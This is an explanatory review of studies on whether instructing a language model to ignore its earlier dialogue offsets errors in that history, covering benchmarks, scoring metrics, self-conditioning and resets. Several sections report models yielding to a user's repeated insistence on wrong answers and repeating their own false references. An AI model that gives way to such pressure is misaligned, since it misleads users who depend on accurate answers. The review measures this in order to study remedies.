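# Can telling a language model to ignore its earlier dialogue offset accumulated errors?

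## What happens when a model is told to ignore its earlier dialogue?

A chat assistant runs on a large language model, a program that predicts how a sequence of text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a conversation, that sequence includes the history, meaning all earlier user messages and the model's own replies. When the history contains false statements, they become part of the input for every later answer, and experiments have found that this makes those answers worse. A simple countermeasure is to tell the model to disregard or discount the history while leaving its text in the input. Developers usually place this ignore instruction in the system prompt, the block of instructions that normally comes before the conversation and should take priority over what users say, though a user can also type it into a message.

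### How the input is assembled

A language model of this kind keeps no record of a conversation between replies. The surrounding software stores the transcript and sends all of it to the model each time the user writes a message. A chat template, a fixed layout that comes with the model, joins the parts into a single sequence: the system prompt, the first user message, the first reply, and so on to the newest message. Markers between the parts show where each begins and whether it came from the operator, the user or the model. The software then adds the model's new reply to the transcript, so the input is longer on the next turn.

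Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, put this process into notation. Their benchmark has 801 sequences of two to five questions in medicine, finance and law, and the model under test supplies all the answers, including the earlier ones that make up its history. With q for a question, a for an answer and M for the model, the answer at turn t is

aₜ = M(q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂, …, qₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, qₜ)

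At turn 10 the list still contains a₂, so the model processes it again, as it did at each of turns 3 to 9. The replies from those turns may also repeat the mistake in a₂ or build on it. An error from turn 2 can therefore affect turn 10 directly, through a₂, and indirectly, through the later replies it influenced.

Suppose a user is preparing a school quiz about Paris, and at turn 2 the model says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 instead of 1889. The table shows three inputs that the software might send at turn 10.

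| Part of the input | Flawed history | Flawed history plus ignore instruction | History deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Help with questions about Paris | Help with questions about Paris; ignore the earlier conversation | Help with questions about Paris |
| Turn 1 | The user requests one-sentence answers and the model agrees | Same text | Absent |
| Turn 2 | The user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and the model answers 1899 | Same text | Absent |
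| Turns 3 to 9 | Seven more questions and replies | Same text | Absent |
| Turn 10 | The user asks how old the tower was when the First World War began | Same text | Same text |

The right answer is 25 years, and a model that relies on turn 2 will answer 15. The version with the ignore instruction is the longest of the three because it contains the whole flawed history, including 1899, plus an extra clause. The software does not hide the earlier turns from the model, so the model can only discount them while computing its answer. Deleting those turns removes 1899, but it also removes the request for one-sentence answers.

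### Soft and hard instructions

Instructions to ignore earlier dialogue vary in strictness. A soft instruction encourages the model to rely less on the history, but the model may still use a helpful fact from an earlier turn. Chen and colleagues used an instruction of this kind, which encouraged the model "to rely primarily on its internal knowledge", meaning what it learned in training. A hard instruction, such as "ignore the conversation above", rules out even helpful facts if the model follows it literally.

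Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested hard instructions on seven downloadable models that are small by current standards, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each dialogue, the user insists three times, with growing confidence, on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The last user message then says: "Ignore my earlier preference completely and answer from factual knowledge only." Even this instruction covers only the user's preference, not the earlier replies in which the model may already have given way.

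The placement of the instruction matters separately from its strength. In the system prompt, it comes before the history, carries the operator's authority, and can be in force from the first turn, before anyone knows whether the conversation will go wrong. In the last user message, it comes after the history, close to where the answer begins, and carries only the user's authority. Comparing the two therefore changes both position and authority. Shnaidman tried both placements. In the system version, he warned the model that earlier user messages might contain pressure toward a wrong answer and told it to ignore unsupported claims. The contrast largely disappears for the two Gemma models in the set, however, because their chat template rejects a separate system role. Shnaidman's software instead added the system prompt to the start of the final user message, after the history, so the "system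 prompt" results for Gemma are in effect results for the last message.

### Scoring long answers

Chen and colleagues grade an answer against a reference that they have broken down into the separate facts a good answer must contain. One language model splits the tested answer into single statements. A second model checks whether the reference supports each statement, contradicts it or does neither, and then compares each reference fact with the full answer.

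One of their questions asks which two additional documents a driver needs to tax a vehicle in Northern Ireland. The reference contains four facts: a paper insurance certificate or a cover note, and an original certificate from the MOT roadworthiness test or evidence of a temporary exemption. A hypothetical 120-token answer might make eight statements, of which the reference supports two, contradicts one and doesn't address five. Of the four facts in the reference, this answer covers two and contradicts one.

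| Measure | Calculation | Imagined answer | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | Supported statements ÷ all statements | 2/8 = 25% | Higher |
| Factual recall | Reference facts covered ÷ all reference facts | 2/4 = 50% | Higher |
| Factual F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 33% | Higher |
| False claim rate | Contradicted statements ÷ all statements | 1/8 = 12.5% | Lower |
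| Misrepresentation rate | Reference facts contradicted ÷ all reference facts | 1/4 = 25% | Lower |
| Hallucination F1 | The F1 formula applied to the two rates above | 17% | Lower |
| Tokens per correct fact | Length of the answer ÷ reference facts covered | 120/2 = 60 | Lower |

The five irrelevant statements lower precision even though they may all be true, so an instruction that only shortens answers can raise factual F1 without adding any facts. This penalty for irrelevant statements also keeps scores low for all the models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the best single-question result of the 13 models in the benchmark, with a factual F1 of 29.0%. Its average precision was 32.2% and its average recall 41.9%. The F1 is lower than both because Chen and colleagues compute it for each question and then take the mean. GPT-4o's hallucination F1 is only 2.3%, since most answers contradict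 nothing in the reference and score zero, which leaves little room for a remedy to show an improvement.

Neither factual F1 nor hallucination F1 determines the other. Chen and colleagues describe an answer with ten statements, five of which correctly cover five of ten reference facts, so factual F1 is 50%. If the other five statements are irrelevant, hallucination F1 is zero. If they contradict the five remaining facts, hallucination F1 is 50%, and factual F1 is still 50%.

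The automatic judge adds some uncertainty. It reached an F1 of 83.6% against the majority verdict of three human annotators on 1,687 items. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge instead, GPT-4o's own factual F1 rose from 29.0% to 38.1%, though the models kept nearly the same ranking. Differences between conditions scored by the same judge are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

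### Truthful and informative answers

Researchers often assess short answers using a scheme from *TruthfulQA*. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) devised it for 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty the question raised. "No comment" and "I don't know" are truthful but uninformative, even if the model could have produced the right answer. Lin and colleagues loosely compare truthfulness and informativeness to precision and recall.

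Each rate is a percentage of all answers, and the most important is the share that are both truthful and informative. A model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100% for truthfulness but 0% on the combined measure. In the original study, 94% of the human participant's answers were truthful, and 87% were both truthful and informative. The best version of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, scored 58% and 21%, so more than a third of its answers were truthful but uninformative. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) reported 75% and 54% for a GPT-3 model with access to a web browser. Their method of truncating answers accidentally left 74 blank, and blank answers count as truthful.

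*Listen to the Layers* (Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues, 2026) still uses the scheme, reporting truthfulness, informativeness, a combined figure labelled T×I, and the share of replies that decline to comment. A product of two rates need not equal the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. If both rates are 60%, their product is 36%, but the true overlap could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

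If an instruction to ignore earlier dialogue makes a model more hesitant, the model will look more truthful even when none of its answers has improved. On Chen and colleagues' measures, the same hesitancy would give a perfect hallucination F1 of zero but also a factual F1 of zero, so the two scores should be reported together. Shnaidman's experiments cannot detect this hesitancy because they use a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and compare only the probabilities of the answer letters, which gives the model no way to decline.

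### The recovery fraction

The clean baseline is the same model's result on the same question without the flawed history. With it, results on different scales can go into one figure, the share of the loss that a remedy wins back:

recovery fraction = (remedy score − flawed score) ÷ (clean score − flawed score)

If a model scored 80 with a clean input and 60 with a flawed history, and an ignore instruction raised the latter score to 65, the instruction would regain 5 of the 20 lost points. The recovery fraction would be 5/20, or 25%. The formula also works for metrics where lower is better, because both differences change sign. A negative fraction therefore normally means that the instruction made performance worse, and a fraction above 100% normally means that the model did better than its clean baseline.

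The baseline determines which harms count as part of the loss. Chen and colleagues compare a question asked at the end of a conversation with the same question asked alone. Their gap therefore includes any harm from the earlier conversation, whether from irrelevant material or from errors, and a recovery fraction computed from it covers both.

The recovery fraction becomes unreliable when the original loss is small, because the loss is the denominator. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B had a factual F1 of 22.91% on single questions and 22.05% at the end of a conversation. That loss of 0.86 points has a p-value of 0.06, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for ruling out chance. A remedy that added 0.43 points would have a recovery fraction of 50%, but if chance moved the remedy's score by up to half a point either way, the fraction could fall anywhere between −8% and 108%. In the earlier example,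 where the loss was 20 points, the same half point would shift the fraction by only 2.5 percentage points. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher after a conversation than without one, so its denominator is negative and a remedy that helped would appear to do harm.

Shnaidman leaves a similar ratio out of one comparison for this reason, calling it "uninformative" where the gap is small or negative, and relies mainly on a pass-or-fail test. In the test's strict form, a model has recovered on a set of questions only if its accuracy is at most one percentage point below the clean baseline and the probability of the user's wrong answer is within 2.5 points of its baseline value. Three further limits cover the probability of the correct answer and how confidently the model chooses. This test is less informative where the loss is large, because a model that regains nine tenths of it can get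 the same failing result as one that regains nothing.

Telling a model to ignore its earlier dialogue usually recovers part of the performance lost to errors in that dialogue, and how much depends on the model, the questions and the measure. On Shnaidman's strict test, hard instructions in either position restored performance to the clean baseline in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and question set, while deleting the history did so in all 14.

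## How much do errors in the history harm later answers?

Accuracy falls slightly over a few turns of ordinary questions and answers. On KnowMT-Bench, the 13 models averaged a factual F1 of 23.6% when they answered a question alone and 21.9% at the end of a conversation. False statements that researchers plant in the history do more damage, especially if they concern the subject of the next question. In long, repetitive tasks, a model's own mistakes make new mistakes more likely, although some models that reason before answering have avoided this.

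### Conversations of two to five turns

The final questions in KnowMT-Bench cover finance (300), law (300) and medicine (201). Chen and colleagues had a language model draft the earlier questions in each conversation, and human annotators then rewrote the drafts to make the conversations realistic. For example, the question about taxing a vehicle in Northern Ireland follows one about the history of vehicle taxation in the UK and another about current policy. Three quarters of the conversations have two or three turns, and only the last answer counts towards the score.

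Factual F1 was lower after a conversation for 12 of the 13 models, and the drop was statistically significant for nine of them. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest drop, from 24.3% to 19.5%. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.9 points, which could be chance.

Most of this loss is in precision, which fell for all 13 models, while recall rose for eight. DeepSeek-V3's precision dropped from 21.0% to 15.8%, but it covered 49% of the reference facts in both settings, and its false claim rate rose only slightly, from 3.85% to 4.00%. The model had mainly added statements that the reference neither supports nor contradicts.

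Hallucination F1 rose for 11 models, but only three increases were significant, mainly because so many answers scored zero with or without a history.

### What length does on its own

Earlier dialogue lengthens the input and may also add errors to it. To test the effect of length, Chen and colleagues cut the history to various sizes and had Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, answer the final question with each version. With more history, the model used more tokens per correct fact. Its factual F1 fell slightly, and its hallucination F1 showed no clear trend.

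Length did little harm in a simpler test either. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, placing each question at turn 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21 and accepting "I don't know" as an answer. The earlier turns held either procedural exchanges without content, talk about a related topic, talk about invented terms, or attempts to push the model towards the wrong answer. As the conversation grew, the odds of a correct rather than a wrong answer rose in eight of the 12 combinations of model and context, did not change significantly in three, and fell in one.

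The exception was Qwen2.5-7B in the misleading conversations. It also replied "I don't know" less often as they grew longer, so a growing share of its replies were confident errors. Phi-4-mini and DeepSeek-7B became more likely to reply "I don't know" as these conversations grew longer. All three models are weak by current standards, and DeepSeek-7B answered only 14% of the questions correctly without any history, so it had plenty of room to improve. Still, as in KnowMT-Bench, the content of the earlier turns mattered more than their number.

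### Errors planted in the history

Chen and colleagues tested how the content of the earlier dialogue affects answers. They selected 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well when asked alone, with a factual F1 of at least 60% and a hallucination F1 of zero, and varied only the turn just before each question. That turn contained true but unrelated material, false and unrelated material, or false and related material. In the Eiffel Tower example, the earlier reply might correctly explain how bread rises, misstate the boiling point of water, or wrongly give 1899 as the year the tower opened.

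Factual F1 was lower with unrelated errors in the history than with unrelated truths, and lower still with related errors. Hallucination F1 rose in the same order. Related errors harmed the answers most and also made them wordier, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a conflict between the history and what the model learned in training.

Choosing questions by their original scores probably inflates the drop from those scores. GPT-4o's average factual F1 on the whole benchmark is 29%, so a threshold of 60% selects roughly its best tenth. Some answers will have passed the threshold because their wording happened to match the reference. Any change to the input can change that wording, so the average would probably fall even if the added text were harmless. Hallucination F1 starts at zero for all 85 questions, so it can only rise.

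Comparisons among the three histories avoid this problem because all of them use the same 85 questions. The gap between scores after true unrelated text and after false related text is therefore a better measure of the harm from errors than the gap between scores with a flawed history and with no history. Likewise, if the clean baseline is the score used to select the questions, even a perfect remedy may appear to recover only part of the loss.

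The selection also limits the test to questions on which GPT-4o already had most of the facts. An instruction to rely on internal knowledge is most likely to work on such questions, because the model has correct facts to draw on.

Errors that arise naturally are less strongly linked to the quality of later answers. In histories that the models had written themselves, the factual F1 of the middle answers had a correlation of 0.36 with that of the final answer. For hallucination F1, the correlation was 0.25. Squaring these correlations shows that the quality of the history is associated with about 13% and 6% of the variation in final scores. Even these figures may overstate the effect of the errors, because a model that knows little about a topic will tend to answer both early and late questions on it badly.

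### When an early error does little harm

A planted error can also have almost no effect. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short biographies, made the first sentence false, and let the model continue. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. They then checked each fact against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google results.

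| Part of the biography | Accurate facts, original first sentence | Accurate facts, altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The second sentence lost half a percentage point, and the rest of the biography lost nothing. In unaltered biographies, an error made another error slightly more likely in the next fact, with a correlation of about 0.1, and had no detectable effect after that. Longer biographies contained a higher proportion of errors, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it can state reliably.

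Much of the difference from the KnowMT-Bench test is probably due to how relevant the errors were to what came next. A wrong birthday has little bearing on which films Ford made, so the model could continue without repeating or using it. Chen and colleagues' related errors concerned the subject of the next question. The alteration was also mild, leaving 83% of the facts in the first sentence accurate. The false sentence was also part of an answer in progress, whereas an error in a conversation belongs to a finished reply that the user has apparently accepted. The biographies show that errors do not always spread, but they don't test errors in finished replies.

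### When a corrected history beats none

If errors in the history cause the harm, correcting them should remove it. Chen and colleagues took 100 of the finance questions and had annotators write accurate answers to all the earlier questions, using search engines and other tools. They replaced Qwen2.5-7B's own answers with these and asked the model the final question again. The model did better with the corrected history than with its own history or no history, as measured by factual F1, hallucination F1 and tokens per correct fact.

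Correcting the history can therefore raise the score above the clean baseline, giving a recovery fraction above 100%. Deleting the history can at best restore the score for the question alone, and a model that obeys a hard instruction to ignore the conversation also loses the benefit of correct earlier answers. The usual size of this benefit is uncertain because the study tested only one small model in one field. The annotators' answers may also have supplied facts that the final question asked for, or given the model a better style to copy.

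Swapping histories between models gave mixed results. With a history written by GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B's factual F1 rose and its hallucination F1 fell, as expected. With a history written by Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o's hallucination F1 rose sharply, but its factual F1 rose too. The weaker model's history made GPT-4o less cautious and more verbose, and its longer answers contained more correct facts as well as more false ones. A remedy that undid this effect would lower both scores, so it would look like a failure to anyone who checked only factual F1.

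The format of the history also matters. In another test, Chen and colleagues merged the earlier turns and the final question into one long message. Factual F1 was then higher than with the question alone, but the model again hallucinated more. Some of the loss in ordinary conversations may therefore come from the chat layout, and correcting errors would not recover that part.

### Self-conditioning

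KnowMT-Bench conversations last at most five turns, so they can't show what happens when a model reads dozens of its own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires neither factual knowledge nor planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

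A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the true total is 40 but the model has said 45, and the next word is worth 7, the correct reply is 52. Each mistake therefore counts only once, and any later errors are new.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on, either because the input was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes.

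To separate the effect of length from the effect of errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier replies were correct, any decline since turn 1 had to come from length. When some were wrong, the input was still about as long, so any further decline had to come from the errors. Accuracy fell even when every earlier reply was correct, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of the errors self-conditioning.

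Larger models mostly overcame the problem of length. DeepSeek-V3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is the ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. Training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its input, and larger models do this better. When the input contains many wrong answers, a likely continuation is another wrong answer.

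The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it replies. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, these models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. Second, the software removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the input, so the model works on each new turn more independently. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to previous answers. When ordinary models were prompted to reason step by step, their accuracy still fell as errors increased.

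It is unclear how far the thinking result extends to factual questions. In that task, the dictionary and the user's words are all in the input, so careful reasoning is enough to find the right number. A factual question may require a date that the model never learned, which it can't recover by reasoning.

The evidence is less rigorous outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated records of failed runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. They judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of research and web tasks, 33% on the shopping simulation WebShop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They judged by hand what led to each failure, and the sample contains no runs in which an agent made an early mistake and recovered.

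### False references that return

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, measured hallucination turn by turn in models from late 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Outside coding, the model under test must cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 failed these checks on an average of 60% of its claims and answers, and GPT-5.2 with thinking enabled failed on 54%.

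In law, research and medicine, the failure rate rose with each turn. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to self-conditioning because the same false references often reappeared. For the research questions, they counted how many false references from the first answer were repeated later.

| Model | False references in the first answers | Number that returned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
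| GPT-5 with thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Across all seven configurations, 137 of 1,860 false references (about 7%) reappeared in later answers. Thinking did not prevent this, and for GPT-5 the share was higher with thinking than without. Such repetition is too rare to explain much of the rise in hallucination, though an early error may also mislead a model in ways that a count of repeated references misses. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since they tended to ask for more detail. Fan and colleagues did not rerun the conversations with corrected histories, which would have distinguished these explanations.

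In coding, the failure rate fell from turn to turn. Those conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to a single function or an unusual case, which gave the model fewer chances to invent a software package or a command. So how the failure rate changes over a conversation depends on what the user asks next as well as on the history.

*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models answering questions about images similarly tended to reinforce their own earlier unsupported claims increasingly as the dialogue went on. However, the study's automated examiner deliberately asks some misleading questions, so its conversations are harder than most real ones.

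### Models of 2026

On KnowMT-Bench, the factual F1 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) fell only from 28.2% to 27.9%, a difference well within chance, and its hallucination F1 stayed at 2.4%. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 1.3 points of factual F1, and its hallucination F1 rose from 3.0% to 4.3%. Each model on this benchmark writes its own history, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may simply put fewer errors into the conversation. It might still be vulnerable to errors from the user or another model.

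Outdated text in the history still causes problems for other recent models. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind KnowMT-Bench) tests what happens when a user proposes a change and then rejects it. For example, a user might order four bags, suggest two, and then decide to stay with four. The paper's benchmark, Intent-Eval, has 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and tool use. Each model received every task in several versions, with all the requirements in one message or spread over several. Of the spread-out versions, one added neutral questions about a requirement, and another added a change that the user proposed and then rejected. The correct answer was the same in every version.

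| Model | All in one message | Spread over several | With neutral questions | With a rejected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.4% | 61.1% | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 93.0% | 63.0% | 60.9% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95.7% | 55.8% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 48.8% | 45.7% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 34.3% | 31.9% | 23.9% |
| Average of all eight models | 91.7% | 55.4% | 51.0% | 47.4% |

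Spreading the task over several messages caused by far the largest loss, 36 points on average. Telling the model to ignore earlier messages can't recover that loss, because those messages contain requirements it needs. A rejected change lowered scores by another 8 points, but neutral questions alone lowered them by more than 4, so the outdated content itself accounts for a little under 4 points.

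The newer models differ a good deal on this last measure. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 7 points lower with a rejected change than with neutral questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less than 2 points lower. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with the rejected change, mainly because the neutral questions cut its programming score from 88% to 58%. The outdated content lowered the score of the small, older Qwen3-8B by over 15 points.

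These figures show that models can treat text as valid after the user has explicitly withdrawn it. They do not directly measure the harm from factual errors, because a rejected request is not a false statement. Among tasks that a model solved without the extra exchange but failed after a rejected change, about 60% of the wrong answers contained the rejected content. Accuracy fell further when rejected changes were repeated. In a test of four models, it dropped by 21 points after four rejected changes, compared with 8 points after four rounds of neutral questions.

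## Does it undo false claims repeated by the user?

Telling a model to ignore a user's false claims usually undoes part of their effect. In Shnaidman's experiments, a final request to ignore the user's preference removed, on average, 59% of the probability that the user's insistence had added to the wrong answer. The share ranged from 7% for a very small model on hard academic questions to 100% for a larger model on popular misconceptions.

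### How the user applies and withdraws the pressure

Shnaidman tested seven models on 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests, giving 14 model-test pairs. TruthfulQA-MC draws on the misconceptions that Lin and colleagues collected, and MMLU-Pro has harder questions from many academic fields, with up to ten options each. For each question, Shnaidman randomly picked one incorrect option, and the user pushed that option with every model. The models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in three sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 in two (2 and 9 billion), Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

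The user first says that the wrong option "might be" the answer, then is "pretty sure" of it, and finally calls it "definitely" correct. The model's answers along the way stay in the history. Next, the user says that the model should maybe ignore this preference. The remedy being tested comes after that, so an ordinary reset is the second request to ignore the pressure.

Shnaidman rescales the probabilities of the option letters to add up to 1. The main measure compares the probability of the pushed wrong answer, w, with and without the earlier conversation:

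hysteresis gap = p(w) after the remedy − p(w) in a clean context

Hysteresis is a physics term for an effect that outlasts its cause. On MMLU-Pro, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer pushed by the user an average probability of 0.091 in a clean context and 0.750 after an ordinary reset, a gap of 0.659. The clean-context probability is subtracted because a model can give some wrong answers a high probability even when the user hasn't pushed them.

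### Nine remedies

| Remedy | Earlier conversation | What the model reads at the end | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset | Kept | The user says "Reset the conversation" and asks the model to ignore the earlier preference | 2 of 14 |
| User retraction | Kept | The user admits that "My previous claim about the answer was incorrect" | 2 of 14 |
| System-prompt reset | Kept | The system prompt warns of possible pressure and adds "Ignore unsupported user claims" | 2 of 14 |
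| Self-verification | Kept | The user asks the model to "internally verify which option is factually correct" | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | Replaced | A note says that "no user claim should be treated as verified evidence" | 11 of 14 |
| Factual reconstruction | Replaced | The question and options, with earlier user claims "excluded as unsupported" | 12 of 14 |
| Truncation | Deleted | The question, with a request to ignore any earlier preference | 14 of 14 |
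| Fresh-context deletion | Deleted | The question alone | 14 of 14 |
| Trusted evidence | Kept | An ordinary reset plus a passage labelled as trusted evidence | No count given |

The system prompt already instructed the model to be careful and independent and to use only factual knowledge, but the user's pressure still swayed it. Adding an explicit warning about that pressure did not raise the count.

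Self-verification restored one more pair, but it had little chance to work because the score depends on the first letter of the reply, so the model could not write out a check before answering. The same request might work better with a model that reasons in writing first.

Deletion was certain to restore all 14 pairs, because without the history the model reads exactly the same text as in the clean context, and the scoring involves no random sampling. Shnaidman therefore treats deletion as a reference point, not a practical remedy. Truncation ends with slightly different wording, so its result was not fixed in advance, but it also removes everything the user said.

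### What counts as restored

The strict test sets five limits, each on an average over a pair's 500 questions.

| Average | Largest permitted change from clean |
|---|---|
| Probability of the pushed wrong answer | 0.025 in either direction |
| Accuracy | 0.010 lower |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.025 lower |
| Entropy | 0.100 higher |
| Probability of the model's top choice | 0.100 lower |

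Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. The limits on entropy and on the top choice exclude remedies that make the user's answer less likely only by spreading probability more evenly over all the options.

Shnaidman also applied a looser rule, which among other things permits a gap of 0.05 and an accuracy loss of 0.03. Under this rule, the ordinary reset, the retraction and the system-prompt reset each restored 3 pairs. The ordinary reset restored Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, all on TruthfulQA. None of the seven models passed on MMLU-Pro.

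The count of two models passing the strict rule with the ordinary reset may be too high. Of the three that passed the looser rule, only Gemma-2-9B, with a gap of 0.009 on TruthfulQA, is within the strict limit of 0.025. Qwen2.5-14B had a gap of 0.037 and Llama-3.1-8B a gap of −0.058. The second strict pass is probably Llama, whose fall below the clean level would have been counted as a success.

### How much the instruction recovers

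Partial recovery varies widely, which pass counts don't show. The table gives the average probability, at each stage, of the wrong answer the user pushed, and the recovery fraction calculated from those probabilities.

| Model | Test | Clean | After pressure | After ordinary reset | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | TruthfulQA | 0.166 | 0.897 | 0.665 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.096 | 0.926 | 0.107 | 99% |
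| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 0.076 | 0.933 | 0.113 | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.105 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.126 | 0.852 | 0.068 | 108% |
| Gemma-2-2B | TruthfulQA | 0.146 | 0.862 | 0.628 | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | TruthfulQA | 0.087 | 0.239 | 0.096 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.925 | 0.726 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.081 | 0.971 | 0.343 | 71% |
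| Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU-Pro | 0.084 | 0.957 | 0.356 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.750 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | 0.085 | 0.972 | 0.267 | 79% |
| Gemma-2-2B | MMLU-Pro | 0.099 | 0.887 | 0.833 | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU-Pro | 0.078 | 0.675 | 0.352 | 54% |

These figures are for the ordinary reset. Shnaidman reports only pass counts for the system-prompt version. The counts are the same for both placements, so the ordinary reset is the best available guide to what the system prompt recovers, but results for individual pairs could still differ.

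Every model recovered more on TruthfulQA than on MMLU-Pro, with overall recovery rates of 74% and 47%. This is probably because the MMLU-Pro questions were harder for the models. They averaged only 37% on them without any pressure, so they often had no firm answer to return to. The two smallest models also recovered much less than larger models in the same families, although Qwen2.5 recovered no more at 14 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

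Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA recovered 99% but still failed, because its accuracy dropped from 70.0% in the clean context to 66.6% after the reset, and the allowed loss was one point. After the reset, it got 51 questions wrong that it had answered correctly in the clean context, and 34 right that it had answered wrongly. Any change in the prompt would probably have caused some of these differences. For the weaker pairs, the damage is clear. After the reset, Mistral-7B got wrong 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions it had answered correctly in the clean context.

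### Overshooting

Llama-3.1-8B ended up assigning the pushed answer on TruthfulQA only about half its clean probability. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) reports a similar reaction in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B. Its scenarios separately vary the relevant evidence and the pressure from someone, such as a manager, who adds no facts. In some settings, instructions made the models follow the pressure less by moving their answers in the opposite direction. A model that overshoots is still influenced by the user's claim, and it will go wrong when the claim is true.

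Retractions can also make models overcorrect. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) gave ten open models problems in which the user withdraws one reason for an answer. In the simplest, a candidate with priority wins, and if nobody has priority, the highest score wins. Accuracy was 100% before the withdrawal. It fell to 46.7% when the user withdrew the priority of a candidate who also had the highest score and so should still have won, because the models often rejected the candidate along with the priority. When the withdrawal changed the right answer, accuracy was 93.1%.

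Park and colleagues then told five of the models to reconsider the evidence that remained. This added an average of 3.2 points across four tasks when the answer should have stayed the same and 1.9 points when it should have changed. Further training on each task added 32 to 53 points when the answer should have stayed the same. *Unable to Forget* (2025) likewise reports only marginal gains from telling models to forget outdated values in a list.

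### Removing the pressure one message at a time

For five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the user's pushes one by one and kept the final request to ignore them.

| Pushes left in the history | Average hysteresis gap |
|---|---|
| Mild, medium and strong | 0.462 |
| Mild and medium | 0.408 |
| Mild only | 0.278 |
| None | 0.001 |

The mild suggestion alone left 60% of the full gap, even though the user had said only that the answer "might be" the wrong option and later asked the model to ignore it. A filter that deleted only the most forceful claims would therefore leave most of the harm. The results varied considerably across the five pairs. With only the mild suggestion left, Mistral-7B had a gap of 0.093 on TruthfulQA and 0.444 on MMLU-Pro.

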